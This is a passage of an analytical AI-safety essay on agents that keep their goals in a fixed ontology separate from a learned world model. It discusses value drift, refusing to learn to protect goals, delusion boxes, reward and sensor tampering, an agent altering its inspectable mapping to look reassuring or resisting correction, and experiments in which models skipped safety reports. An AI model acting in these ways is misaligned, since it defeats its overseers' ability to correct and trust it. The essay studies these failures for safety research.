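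*Orthogonality is expensive* describes a disadvantage of modularity that arises even without competition. In a fully modular agent, the world model, the planner and the reward function are separate parts, and a programmer can replace any of them without changing the others. Such an agent has to plan from scratch at every step and remember facts that are irrelevant to its present goal in case they matter for a later one. Many trained agents avoid this work by learning directly which actions or situations lead to reward. The goal is then not stored separately, and what the agent learned for one reward may be useless for another. According to the essay, this is a trade-off, and different agents will probably settle at different points along it. A commenter added that large pretrained models keep limited flexibility, because they can pursue any goal that a person in their training data might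 plausibly have had.

A two-model agent doesn't need full modularity, since it never swaps its goal for another. It can store the translated scores of familiar situations and use φ only for unfamiliar ones, or after O1 has changed. If it scores a million plans between changes to O1 and most of them involve familiar situations, it avoids nearly all the translation. But it then risks treating the stored scores as the goal and no longer going back to O0.

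### Simpler values or translated ones?

Richard Ngo, who also proposed goal-models, thinks something like this may happen to AI systems. *Value systematization* describes how an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. People who become utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Ngo says the agent trades off simplicity against "conservatism", his term for preserving its existing values and goals.

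Ngo counts a value as simple if the agent can express it in concepts it already uses to predict the world. He remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. In a two-model agent, each time O1 drops one of O0's concepts, the goal becomes harder to express in terms the agent uses for anything else, and the pressure to restate it grows. But Ngo notes that simple values may require complicated strategies, so simplifying an agent's values may not make the agent as a whole any simpler.

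A commenter who had once held a nearly identical view replied that the original values still determine what an agent pursues. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and starts planning on the scale of whole countries may aim for a stronger economy, because that is easier to reason about than its effects on two people. They have translated their original value into a larger-scale goal and stored it, but the economy still matters to them only because of Alice and Bob. People do sometimes forget where such a stored value came from and start to care about it for its own sake. The commenter attributed this to humans learning their values throughout life, and thought that an ideal agent would never forget where a stored value came from.

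Ngo answered that a new high-level concept often changes the low-level ones beneath it. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they realised that this idea had never been properly defined. Values can be poorly defined too. Someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, and a broader value would supply one. Another reader wondered why that person would need a procedure, since people usually follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time.

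The two then tried a simpler case, an agent that wants one particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. The commenter argued that learning how the rest of the machine works gives this agent no reason to want anything else. Ngo listed possible reasons. The gear may wear down, so the agent has to decide what counts as the same gear. Relativity makes the length of a minute depend on the observer. Or the agent may realise that it had really cared about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter classed these as ontological crises, or as discoveries about what the agent had wanted all along, and thought neither was the same as systematization. They eventually agreed that an agent has no reason to change a value if the value doesn't conflict with any others and the agent's model is correct at the level where the value is defined.

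For two-model agents, that agreement covers only the easy cases. The heating agent's concept of a warm room still describes ordinary rooms well, so it can learn about molecules without pressure to change its goal. The telescope agent does face that pressure, because its model was wrong about the ether at every level. Ngo and the commenter still disagreed about how strongly agents prefer simple values. The commenter pointed out that this preference would have to be stronger than the values it was simplifying, and that having no values would be simplest. Neither had measurements, and Ngo himself thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

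### Byrnes's dilemma

Designers can also try to keep an AI's desires from changing by intervening from outside. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as a brain does. One learning process improves its model of the world, and a separate process updates its desires in response to rewards. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates only their model of the world, while a person who tries a new activity and loves it also acquires a desire.

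If the designers let the desire updates continue, the AI's desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for human approval might discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. If the designers stop the updates, perhaps once the AI has come to want "human flourishing", the AI will keep learning about the world, and the loose bundle of associations that makes up its concept of flourishing will change. Stopping that learning too wouldn't help, because the AI needs it to get anything important done. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

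In this second case, the designers have fixed how much the AI wants human flourishing but not what it counts as human flourishing. A two-model agent keeps both fixed, since its O0 never changes. In a reply to Byrnes, a commenter wondered how well even humans extend their morality to truly unfamiliar situations. Ancient Egyptians would probably disapprove of the modern world, where hardly anyone worships Ra, although they might change their minds after enough reflection. The only general solution the commenter knew of was "pure conservatism", which means freezing both the values and the representations they rest on, as a two-model agent does.

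Pure conservatism would have the Egyptians keep the duty to worship Ra, along with every false belief that the duty depends on. It would stop concepts from drifting, but Byrnes also worries about new situations that fit some of a concept's associations and not others. He imagines an AI that values corrigibility (roughly, staying under human correction) and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. It is unclear whether doing so would be corrigible. Freezing the concept adds no guidance on this question, so in a two-model agent the answer would have to come from φ.

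Byrnes expects that an AI would usually want to stop the updates itself, for much the same reason Omohundro gives. For example, a man halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war will refuse a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Byrnes calls this a very strong default, not a certainty, because people are often happy for their desires to change as they get older. One reader doubted that far more intelligent agents would accept such changes, since ordinary people don't optimise hard enough to think of protecting their goals.

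Another comment in the same discussion, relevant to whether U would survive, compares two attitudes to a smelly passage on the way to work. Someone who merely dislikes the smell when it reaches them will gladly wear a mask that blocks it, but someone who wants never to walk through smelly places will see that the mask doesn't help. Only the second attitude covers the future, and an agent has a reason to protect an attitude only if it covers the future. So if U is only a reaction to the present state of the world, the agent's longer-term plans may involve working around U or removing it.

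### Physics students and lost faith

People are a tempting test case because they change their ontology all the time, but an imperfect one because they can't rewrite their own code. In the comments under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one reader was surprised that anyone thought goals were hard to maintain, and pointed out that physics undergraduates don't usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Someone replied that it depends on the change, because losing belief in an all-powerful, all-good creator certainly can alter a person's goals.

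A defender of the essay then asked whether a college course makes students orders of magnitude smarter, since the essay was about large gains in intelligence. The argument turned to causes. The essay claimed that more intelligence leads to new ontologies, which lead to new goals. But if students keep their goals through a new ontology and would lose them only through an enormous gain in intelligence, that would suggest that intelligence changes goals by some other route, with the new ontology as a side effect. The defender called this preposterous and left the discussion.

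The two examples are easy to reconcile. A taste for paintings doesn't depend on any particular view of particles, so learning quantum mechanics doesn't undermine it, whereas a wish to please God depends on there being a God. The students are also weak evidence for keeping goals in a separate model, because a student would go on liking paintings after the course whether their desires belonged to an old model or to a single model that included both paintings and quantum fields.

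### Do scientific ideas replace intuitive ones?

Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether people keep their old model of the world when they learn a better one. The traditional view was that they don't. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares this view to remodelling a house in a way that erases the original layout. The rival view is that the old, intuitive theory coexists with the new, scientific one.

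Shtulman and Valcarcel asked whether scientific knowledge replaces earlier intuitions in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), and published their main study as *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements while the researchers measured their speed and accuracy. On half of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", intuition and science agree. The other half involved the same kind of relation but set intuition against science, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". If science had replaced intuition, the students should have handled both kinds equally well. Instead, they were slower and less accurate when intuition and science conflicted.

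The conflicting statements may simply have been harder, so researchers match them closely with statements that don't conflict. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young give the example of "bubbles have weight", which people verify more slowly and less accurately than "bricks have weight". The 128 statements in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* came in pairs about the same concept, and the two kinds averaged 8.8 and 8.9 words. Matching can't remove every difference, since people may have heard more about the weight of bricks than the weight of bubbles. But the same pattern appears in subjects as different as astronomy, fractions, germs and heat.

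Shtulman and a colleague gave the task to 104 younger adults, who averaged about 20 years old, and 48 older adults, who averaged 65. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but their intuitive theories had persisted for more than four decades after they learned the scientific theories that contradict them.

Other tasks give similar results. When undergraduates have to decide quickly whether things are alive, they make the same mistakes as preschoolers, classifying some moving objects as alive and some motionless living things as not alive. People with Alzheimer's disease make these mistakes even with plenty of time, and define life by motion. According to *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, even expert biologists under time pressure fall back on an intuitive theory in which plants are non-living, and physical scientists endorse statements such as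 "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe".

*Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites brain imaging evidence that areas involved in inhibition become more active when people reason about counterintuitive science, presumably because they have to suppress the intuitive answer first. Shtulman says in a report from Occidental College that scientific knowledge masks first intuitions without replacing them.

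These experiments are strong evidence that an old model can survive alongside a better one. But a two-model agent is set up somewhat differently. The students' two theories apply to the same factual questions and interfere with each other, so people seem to have two predictive models, while the agent is designed to have one.

### Divided beliefs and undivided wants

Philosophers have also described minds that contain conflicting beliefs. In a 1982 paper, David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind at once and decided that the street and the railway both ran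 roughly northeast to southwest.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed this idea by describing a mind by what information it can use for each purpose. For example, someone may immediately confirm that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but still get stuck on a crossword clue for a word with that ending. In these terms, a two-model agent uses O1 to forecast and O0 to decide what is worth having.

A two-model agent can see every contradiction between its models and have no mistaken belief to correct, because it doesn't believe O0. In Lewis's story, by contrast, Lewis had to revise his beliefs once he noticed the conflict, because he held all of them to be true. The need for consistent beliefs therefore gives the agent no reason to merge its models. It might still merge them because translating between them takes work, or because it has a preference for simple values like the one Ngo describes.

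In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Dai suggests that people keep their old values along with their old ontology. This goes further than the philosophers' account, which covers only beliefs. The experiments fit what he says about ontology, and we would expect the extra effort of suppressing intuition if people had to call up science deliberately. But the experiments don't test what he says about values. A student's hesitation over whether fire is made of matter doesn't show whether she wants a fire in the old sense or the new one.

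Fears are closer to goals than judgements about fire are. Byrnes discusses people whose terror of harmless garden spiders can survive thousands of encounters. In his view, the thought of a spider triggers the fear, and the fear serves as its own confirmation, so the reaction never gets corrected. Changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. The old evaluation persists alongside a better belief, but most people with such a fear would be glad to lose it, so it is a poor model for an agent that protects its goals on purpose.

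He also suggests that compassion involves selective freezing. On his hypothesis, the brain has a learned detector for other people, which it updates only when faces, voices or touch indicate that someone is there, but still uses at other times. This could explain why someone would refuse to destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small treat, even if nobody would find out. It would also mean that part of human motivation stays fixed while the rest of the mind learns, though only until another person is present, whereas O0 is fixed permanently.

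Byrnes gives another reason why human goals may seem steadier than they are. When people ask themselves whether an unfamiliar situation would count as human flourishing, they check their own reactions to it and apply the term to whatever seems good. The concept appears to extend perfectly to new cases because they are extending it as they go. If so, what looks like an old goal persisting through a change of ontology may be a new judgement described with the old term. An agent that relied on a frozen O0 would have no such source of new judgements.

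Human goals may not belong to a single old model. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value isn't one piece of brain tissue, one concept or one plan. In its example, someone sees an old friend and feels a rush of warmth, which soon fades because the habits of being together have become unfamiliar. The friendship had depended on those habits as well as the feeling, so preserving the concept of the friend wouldn't have preserved the friendship. The essay limits this claim to people as they are now, and allows that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

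## Could the agent protect its goals by refusing to learn?

An agent that refuses to edit its own goals may still lose them through learning. If it expects an experiment to teach it something that would change what it wants, it has the same reason to avoid the experiment as to avoid a bad edit to its code. Avoiding the experiment would be strange for a rational agent because, by a standard result in decision theory, free information never lowers its expected utility.

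### What free information is worth

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this result in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson proved the central point in 1931. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, state it informally: a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before it chooses what to do. "Free" rules out everything the agent counts as a cost, including time and lost opportunities. In symbols:

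Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Here e is a possible result of the observation, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a once the agent knows that result. On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have chosen without looking.

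As an invented example, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and an agent has three plans:

| | Worth if the first hypothesis is true | Worth if the second is true | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Plan B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without further information, the agent takes plan C and expects 6. If a free experiment would reveal which hypothesis is true, it can take A or B accordingly and expects 10.

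Now suppose that learning the second hypothesis would also change the agent's goals. It would then choose a plan to suit its new goals, and that plan is worth 0 by its present goals. Running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is less than the 6 it can get from plan C, so the agent chooses not to run the experiment.

With these numbers, though, the agent refuses the experiment only if a change to its goals is both likely and damaging. If learning the second hypothesis changes its goals with probability c, the experiment is worth 10 − 5c, which is more than 6 as long as c is below 0.8.

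This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the proof assumes that the agent's goals won't change. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs properly and then choose the best act. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from the experiment and then picks the worst act available. An agent whose goals are about to change is a milder case, because it may later choose an act that is not the best by its present goals. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* reconstructs the proof and explicitly states the assumption that the agent's basic desires don't change.

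*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) gives a formal economic model of similar behaviour. In it, a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time decides whether to consume something that may harm them later. They can find out how harmful it is for free, but they can't commit to what they will do with the answer, so they may stop learning early. A smoker, for example, might prefer not to find out that cigarettes are less dangerous than they feared, because they would then smoke more than they now want to. In the model, this ignorance leaves all of the person's successive selves better off than complete learning would.

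### How could learning change a goal?

Most learning doesn't change what an agent wants. The heating agent can find out that a cold night is coming and still want a warm room. But when a goal is defined over parts of the model that learning rewrites, learning can change the goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses an agent whose reward function takes the internal states of its own predictive model as input. If further training changes those states, the same reward function may start rewarding different situations. The paper shows that an agent that plans for this may have a reason to preserve its predictive model by refusing to learn. The result is tentative because the paper's method, which traces causes and effects through a diagram, can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present.

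Designers can partly prevent an agent from refusing to learn by making learning automatic. In Hibbard's design, the agent judges changes to its utility function by their predicted consequences, but it learns its world model from what has already happened. It therefore can't reject an update to the model based on the update's predicted consequences, although it could still avoid gathering the evidence that would prompt one.

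Everitt and colleagues also mention that the agent could preserve its objective by updating the reward function to match each change in the predictive model. A two-model agent does this by refitting φ. If the agent expects the refitting to work, it expects its later choices to serve its present goals, and the experiment in the example is worth 10 again. If it expects φ to fail whenever the second hypothesis is true, the experiment may be worth only 5. An agent that plans in O0 alone avoids this risk but gains nothing from the experiment, because what O1 learns never affects its choices.

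Designers could also get the agent to learn by making it plan as if its present goals will guide all its future choices, even though they won't. It then expects 10 and runs the experiment, but it still gets only 5 on average, as measured by its present goals.

A better alternative follows from Ahmed and Salow's advice to make the act depend on the answer to a question. The agent could build a switch that starts plan A or plan B depending on the result, and never look at the result. The agent would then get 10 without a second world model. But to build the switch, it must know the possible results in advance, and an ontological crisis usually comes from a discovery the agent couldn't have described beforehand.

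*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows it may make such a discovery. The agent can't predict what would make it abandon its world view, but it estimates how likely each action is to lead to a surprise of this kind and how good or bad the surprise would be. The paper isn't about changing goals, but its model is easy to apply to them. Suppose an experiment is worth 10 if it produces no surprise, and the alternative is worth 6. If a surprise is worth 0, the agent runs the experiment as long as the chance of one is below 40%. If a surprise is worth −100, because the agent would afterwards work against its present goals, the limit falls to about 3.6%. An agent like this would avoid fundamental physics. Keeping its goals in O0 would remove its reason to do so, but only if it trusted φ to cope with a discovery that nobody had foreseen.

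Even an agent with fixed goals can have a reason to avoid learning something. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, and an observer who can tell the direction only to within one position. The observer can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, with the observer always choosing the losing bet, so it would have been better not to look. The case is controversial because it assumes that the observer treats the three positions as equally likely and can't work out more from the glance. If such a case is possible, keeping the goals in a separate model doesn't help, because the fault is in how the agent learns.

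### The delusion box

A two-model agent that is willing to learn can still cheat. The separation protects U, but the score also depends on φ, the sensor readings that reach O0, and O0's current information about the state of the world. The agent may be able to alter all three.

The standard thought experiment on this question is the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider how four kinds of agent would use it, though they don't give full proofs. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could earn without the box. The threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to make success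 appear sooner than it could achieve it. An agent that seeks correct predictions sets the box to show something easy to predict. Of the four, only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about.

Designers of a two-model agent have to keep the reward for prediction from influencing the choice of actions, as well as keeping the goal from influencing the predictions. Rewarding accurate forecasts seems a natural way to train O1, since accuracy has nothing to do with goals such as warm rooms or diamonds. But if that reward also influences the agent's actions, the agent can improve its accuracy by staring at a blank wall, like the agent that seeks correct predictions.

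Hibbard's remedy, computing utility from an inferred model of the environment, gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working. In one of his two examples, a directly observable variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. With unaltered observations, it predicts three of every four values correctly and guesses the fourth correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

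This protection depends on the world being hard to predict. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model needs no more observations, so it has no reason to prefer accurate ones. His approach also requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. O0 is inaccurate by definition. A two-model agent should therefore use O1 to infer what is happening and φ to translate the result, because if it infers with O0, it may hold a match to the thermometer.

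### Tampering with the translation

Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering. In their running example, a simulated robot should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, some floor tiles control how much reward each object earns, and an ordinary reward-seeking agent tampers with the reward function by changing those tiles so that rocks earn reward too. In another version, the agent can tamper with the reward function's input by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. In a two-model agent, U and φ together act as the reward function, so rewriting φ is the first kind of tampering and heating the thermometer is the second.

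The paper describes several design principles that remove incentives to tamper, some of which designers can combine:

| Design principle | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for changes | The agent scores the future with today's function and foresees that its later self may use another | It may protect today's function, including its mistakes |
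| Current reward function, ignoring changes | The agent scores the future with today's function and plans as if that function will guide all its later actions | It may put itself where it can't achieve a goal it receives later |
| Direct learning | The agent treats the intended function as an unknown fact and human feedback as evidence about it | It may go to harmful lengths to get more evidence, such as interrogating people |
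| Counterfactual reward function | The agent uses the function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | It may ignore a real correction |
| History-based reward | The function scores the whole record of actions and observations | A suitable function exists in principle but may be hard to write |
| Belief-based reward | The function scores the states of the predictive model, as Hibbard proposed | The agent may seek out states that the function misreads |

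The two versions of the current-function principle give the agent different incentives to change φ. Suppose the diamond maximiser can turn a store of carbon-12 into 100 diamonds or a store of carbon-14 into 101, but φ counts only the carbon-12 ones as diamond. If the agent scores its plans with the φ it will have afterwards, it gains by changing φ to count carbon-14 too. It would gain even more by changing φ to count every rock on Earth as diamond. If it scores its plans with today's φ, it gains nothing from these changes, but it may also resist an engineer who wants to correct φ.

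The previous section suggested getting around this resistance by making the best match between O0 and the current predictive model part of the goal. But this has a loophole if the agent scores its plans with the map that a future search will find. De Blanc's program found different maps from different starting points. An agent that could choose the starting point, or decide which experiments O1 learns from, could steer the search towards a map that favours its plans. Searching for the best match doesn't guarantee the condition that Everitt and colleagues describe for preventing this, which is that the expected result of the learning process must be the same whatever the agent does.

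The agent could also tamper with O0's beliefs. O0's rules are fixed, but its estimate of the room's present state has to change as the room does. An agent that scores what O0 will contain tomorrow can raise its score by writing "warm" into O0. This edit gains nothing if the agent instead scores what O1 predicts about tomorrow's room, translated through today's φ, because the room will still be cold.

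Preventing tampering also conflicts with allowing inspection. A possible advantage of keeping φ separate was that engineers could read it. But the guarantees for the two current-function designs assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If engineers read φ to decide whether to trust the agent, φ also affects the world through them. The agent may then have a reason to change φ so that it looks reassuring.

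The separation therefore removes the agent's incentive to avoid evidence that would redefine its goal, and the related incentive to stop O1 from learning, as long as the agent trusts φ to stay accurate as O1 changes. The agent still has an incentive to raise its score without achieving the goal, but now by changing φ, the search that produces φ, or O0's inputs and beliefs. Whether it does so depends mostly on whether it scores its plans with the current versions of these or with the versions it could create.

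### Wishful forecasts

An agent that deliberately refuses to learn has an accurate idea of what learning would do to it. Goals can also interfere with learning less deliberately, by making an agent overestimate the chances of what it wants. An informal argument from March 2026, based on personal observation rather than measurements, describes this in people. Someone who can't bear a possible future may avoid imagining it, or dismiss it as improbable, and then be unprepared when it happens. The proposed remedy is to simulate possible futures without favouring any, and to apply one's wishes only when choosing the next action.

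The mechanism is easy to reproduce in an artificial agent. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of working, but the agent spends 90 of its 100 simulations on futures in which it works. If the agent treats the share of successful simulations as a probability, it will be 90% confident. It can safely simulate promising futures more often if it corrects its estimate for that oversampling. Keeping the goal in O0 doesn't ensure that it makes this correction, because the same planner may decide what O1 simulates.

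*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) gives a formal economic model in which an agent's preferences distort both the odds it assigns within a model and its choice between competing models. A two-model agent could be open to both distortions. It can use φ to work out how good its prospects look under each candidate for O1, and it might adopt the one under which they look best. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that direct evidence of wishful thinking in humans is more mixed than the idea's familiarity suggests, though it is clear in some settings. Bettors, for example, back the outcomes they want despite the odds.

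There is little experimental work on motivated belief in AI agents. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) is the closest test of distortion. It gave eight language models ambiguous safety documents from a fictional company. Some of the 3,600 trials included an instruction to maximise profit, which raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to inform the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. With that instruction, the models also rated the same evidence as less severe. The effect ranged from more than 15 points in two models to none in Claude Haiku 4.5.

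In a follow-up with four models, a profit objective raised dismissive judgements by 8.3 points, while a safety objective had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the profit objective changes what the models perceive. The results don't quite establish this, because a model could lower its severity rating to suit its instructions without believing the lower rating. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of the reasoning traces. An instruction to use sound business judgement also had nearly as much effect as the profit objective, at 7.2 points, so some of the shift may come from the business setting and not from wanting a particular outcome.

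Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether four models would open a safety report before deploying a system. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and a cancelled deployment earned nothing. In a test on 50 selected scenarios, all four models always opened the report when it was free and created no obligations, as they should under Good's theorem. When a bad finding could delay or cancel the deployment, o3 opened the report only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%, while the other two still always did. When the models had a duty to fix any problem but the deployment could not be cancelled, o3's rate rose to 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 96%.

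The behaviour of o3 resembles the refusal in the invented example, since looking could lead to a later decision that has no value under the present objective. But much of the models' reluctance to look seems to have come from weighing the odds badly, which is a simpler explanation than protecting a goal. If every problem would have caused a failure, looking without a penalty is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. In the main experiment, where looking often carried a penalty, this increase in risk raised the inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that weren't already looking nearly every time. When the models explained why they skipped the report, they never gave a wish not to know as the reason, although Tafveez also found that their explanations often left out what had changed their decisions.

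*OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 language models for a general bias in their forecasts by asking for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. Fourteen leaned towards success, while Anthropic's two frontier models leaned towards failure. This measures a preference for good outcomes in general, which may have nothing to do with a model's own goals. In all three experiments, the goals came from the instructions or were absent, and nothing the models could learn would have changed those goals.

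## Is the separation a safety feature or a way to fail?

The 2016 commenter who proposed anchoring an agent to its first ontology did so for safety, and the case for it is easy to make. People chose O0, so they can read it and check what the agent's goal is. Nothing the agent learns can change that goal without their knowledge. People can also compare the agent's two models and investigate any disagreement.

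Each benefit has a matching weakness. The model that people can read may have little to do with how the agent behaves. A goal that new discoveries can't change gives no weight to harms found later. And a plan can look good in O0, cause no disagreement between the models, and still be bad.

### Harms that O0 leaves out

Suppose the living room also has a gas fire with a blocked flue, and O0 represents the fire as a second radiator. O1 correctly predicts that lighting it will warm the room to 21 degrees and fill it with carbon monoxide. O0 contains no gases, so φ maps this prediction to "a warm room", U scores it 1, and the agent lights the fire. The predicted carbon monoxide has no effect on the score. A better φ wouldn't help, because O0 has no state that includes carbon monoxide.

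A one-model agent that had restated its goal in terms of moving molecules would also light the fire, because the original goal was only about warmth, so the separation doesn't cause the problem. It does make the problem harder to fix. In a one-model agent, the designers can change the goal to account for carbon monoxide in the terms the agent already uses for forecasting, but in a strict two-model agent they would first have to add gases to O0, which must never change. Telling the agent to disturb the world as little as possible doesn't help, because O0 registers only changes in things it represents.

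Learned world models can have similar gaps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. Some systems learn only what helps them plan for a reward. MuZero, for example, plans without reconstructing its observations. A model like that can be good enough for its task and still omit a hazard.

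The 2016 commenter did allow the values to move from O0 to the new ontology, but only after the two ontologies agreed on questions of value. This makes the separation temporary, because after the move the goal and the predictions are in the same model again.

How much protection this gives depends on the questions testers ask. If they pick situations at random, a mapping that is wrong in 1% of situations has a 37% chance of passing 100 questions and a 5% chance of passing 300. If it is wrong in 0.1% of situations, they need about 3,000 questions to reduce its chance of passing to 5%. Even then, an agent that searches through many plans may find errors the testers missed.

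The gas fire shows a worse problem. Compare a mapping that counts every warm room as good with one that makes an exception for poisonous air. If the testers ask only about ordinary rooms, both mappings pass. If they ask about all rooms and take O0's answers as correct, the safer mapping fails, because in O0 a warm room is good whatever is in the air. So the rule can stop an agent from losing its original values, but it doesn't distinguish a corrupted value from an improved one.

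### Reviewing a plan in familiar terms

A readable O0 is most useful if it lets people review plans before the agent carries them out. Taylor describes two ways to do this when an AI's ontology differs from a human's.

The reviewers can forecast the plan's results in the human ontology. But suppose the AI intends to solve a problem with nanotechnology, and the human ontology doesn't predict that nanotechnology will do anything. The plan will then appear to do almost nothing. This error is particularly bad because people are likely to approve a plan that seems to have no effects, whereas they will give at least some attention to one that the ontology wrongly forecasts as a disaster.

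Alternatively, the reviewers can forecast in the AI's ontology and map the result back into the human one. Taylor expects this to be more accurate and thinks it might expose mistakes in the utility function, but she thinks the mapping is the more likely source of error. The review is weak at catching mapping errors because the reviewers' summary comes through the same φ that the agent used to score the plan. If φ classifies a room full of tiny machines as tidy, the agent gets credit for a tidy room and the reviewers read that the room is tidy. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a world model's evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is independent enough of what it evaluates.

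Doing both reviews is better than doing only one. In the nanotechnology case, one review predicts that the plan will have almost no effect, and the other predicts that it will solve the problem. The mismatch shows that the plan depends on something missing from O0, though it doesn't show whether the missing part is dangerous.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) goes further and makes the readable model a condition for acting. It describes systems with a world model, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and people should be able to audit it. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

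The AI that proposes the plans can be a black box with any internal model of the world. That model corresponds to O1, and the audited model corresponds to O0. The audited model constrains what happens because the verifier must approve every output. This is the best available answer to the worry that the readable model has no effect on what the system does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the AI can completely satisfy, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. The agents discussed so far maximise U, so they always have a reason to look for a plan that scores a little higher. The black box may still be maximising something else inside the limits, though.

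The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator is level 1, and a set of causal models that experts have fully audited is level 3. Level 4 requires proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of physics. Leaving out probabilities, the condition for a sound abstraction is:

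a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

Here x is a detailed state of the world, f gives the detailed states that can come next, a translates detailed states into simple ones, and g gives the simple states that the simple model allows next. The simple model must allow the translation of whatever happens. De Blanc's φ is chosen to match two models as closely as possible, but here the simple model can be much too cautious, allowing outcomes that can't happen, as long as it includes every outcome that can.

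If opening the window actually cools the room by 5 degrees, a model that forecasts a drop of exactly 2 degrees is unsound, but one that forecasts a drop of between 0 and 10 is sound. Such a wide range can rule out safe actions. If the room is at 20 degrees and must stay above 14, opening the window is safe, but the verifier has to reject it because the model allows a drop to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues still want world models to err towards too wide a range where feasible. Because nobody can model people both readably and accurately, they suggest that the model list a range of possible human behaviour and that the plan be safe for all of it.

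They give a simple bound for the gaps that remain. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 per hour, the bound is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about 1 in 870,000 per hour.

The paper therefore suggests approving the system for short periods and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. When they appear, a backup system takes over, since switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic wouldn't be safe.

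It is hard to know ε, because a proof within the model can't supply it. Its value may also change. If the black box searches for plans that pass, it may favour the ones where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a stand-in for harm can fail under strong optimisation, so the specification may need to be very accurate.

They also answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument that an accurate O1 can exist, but a much weaker one that people could read it. They say that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model has to include human beings.

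### Where the programme stands in 2026

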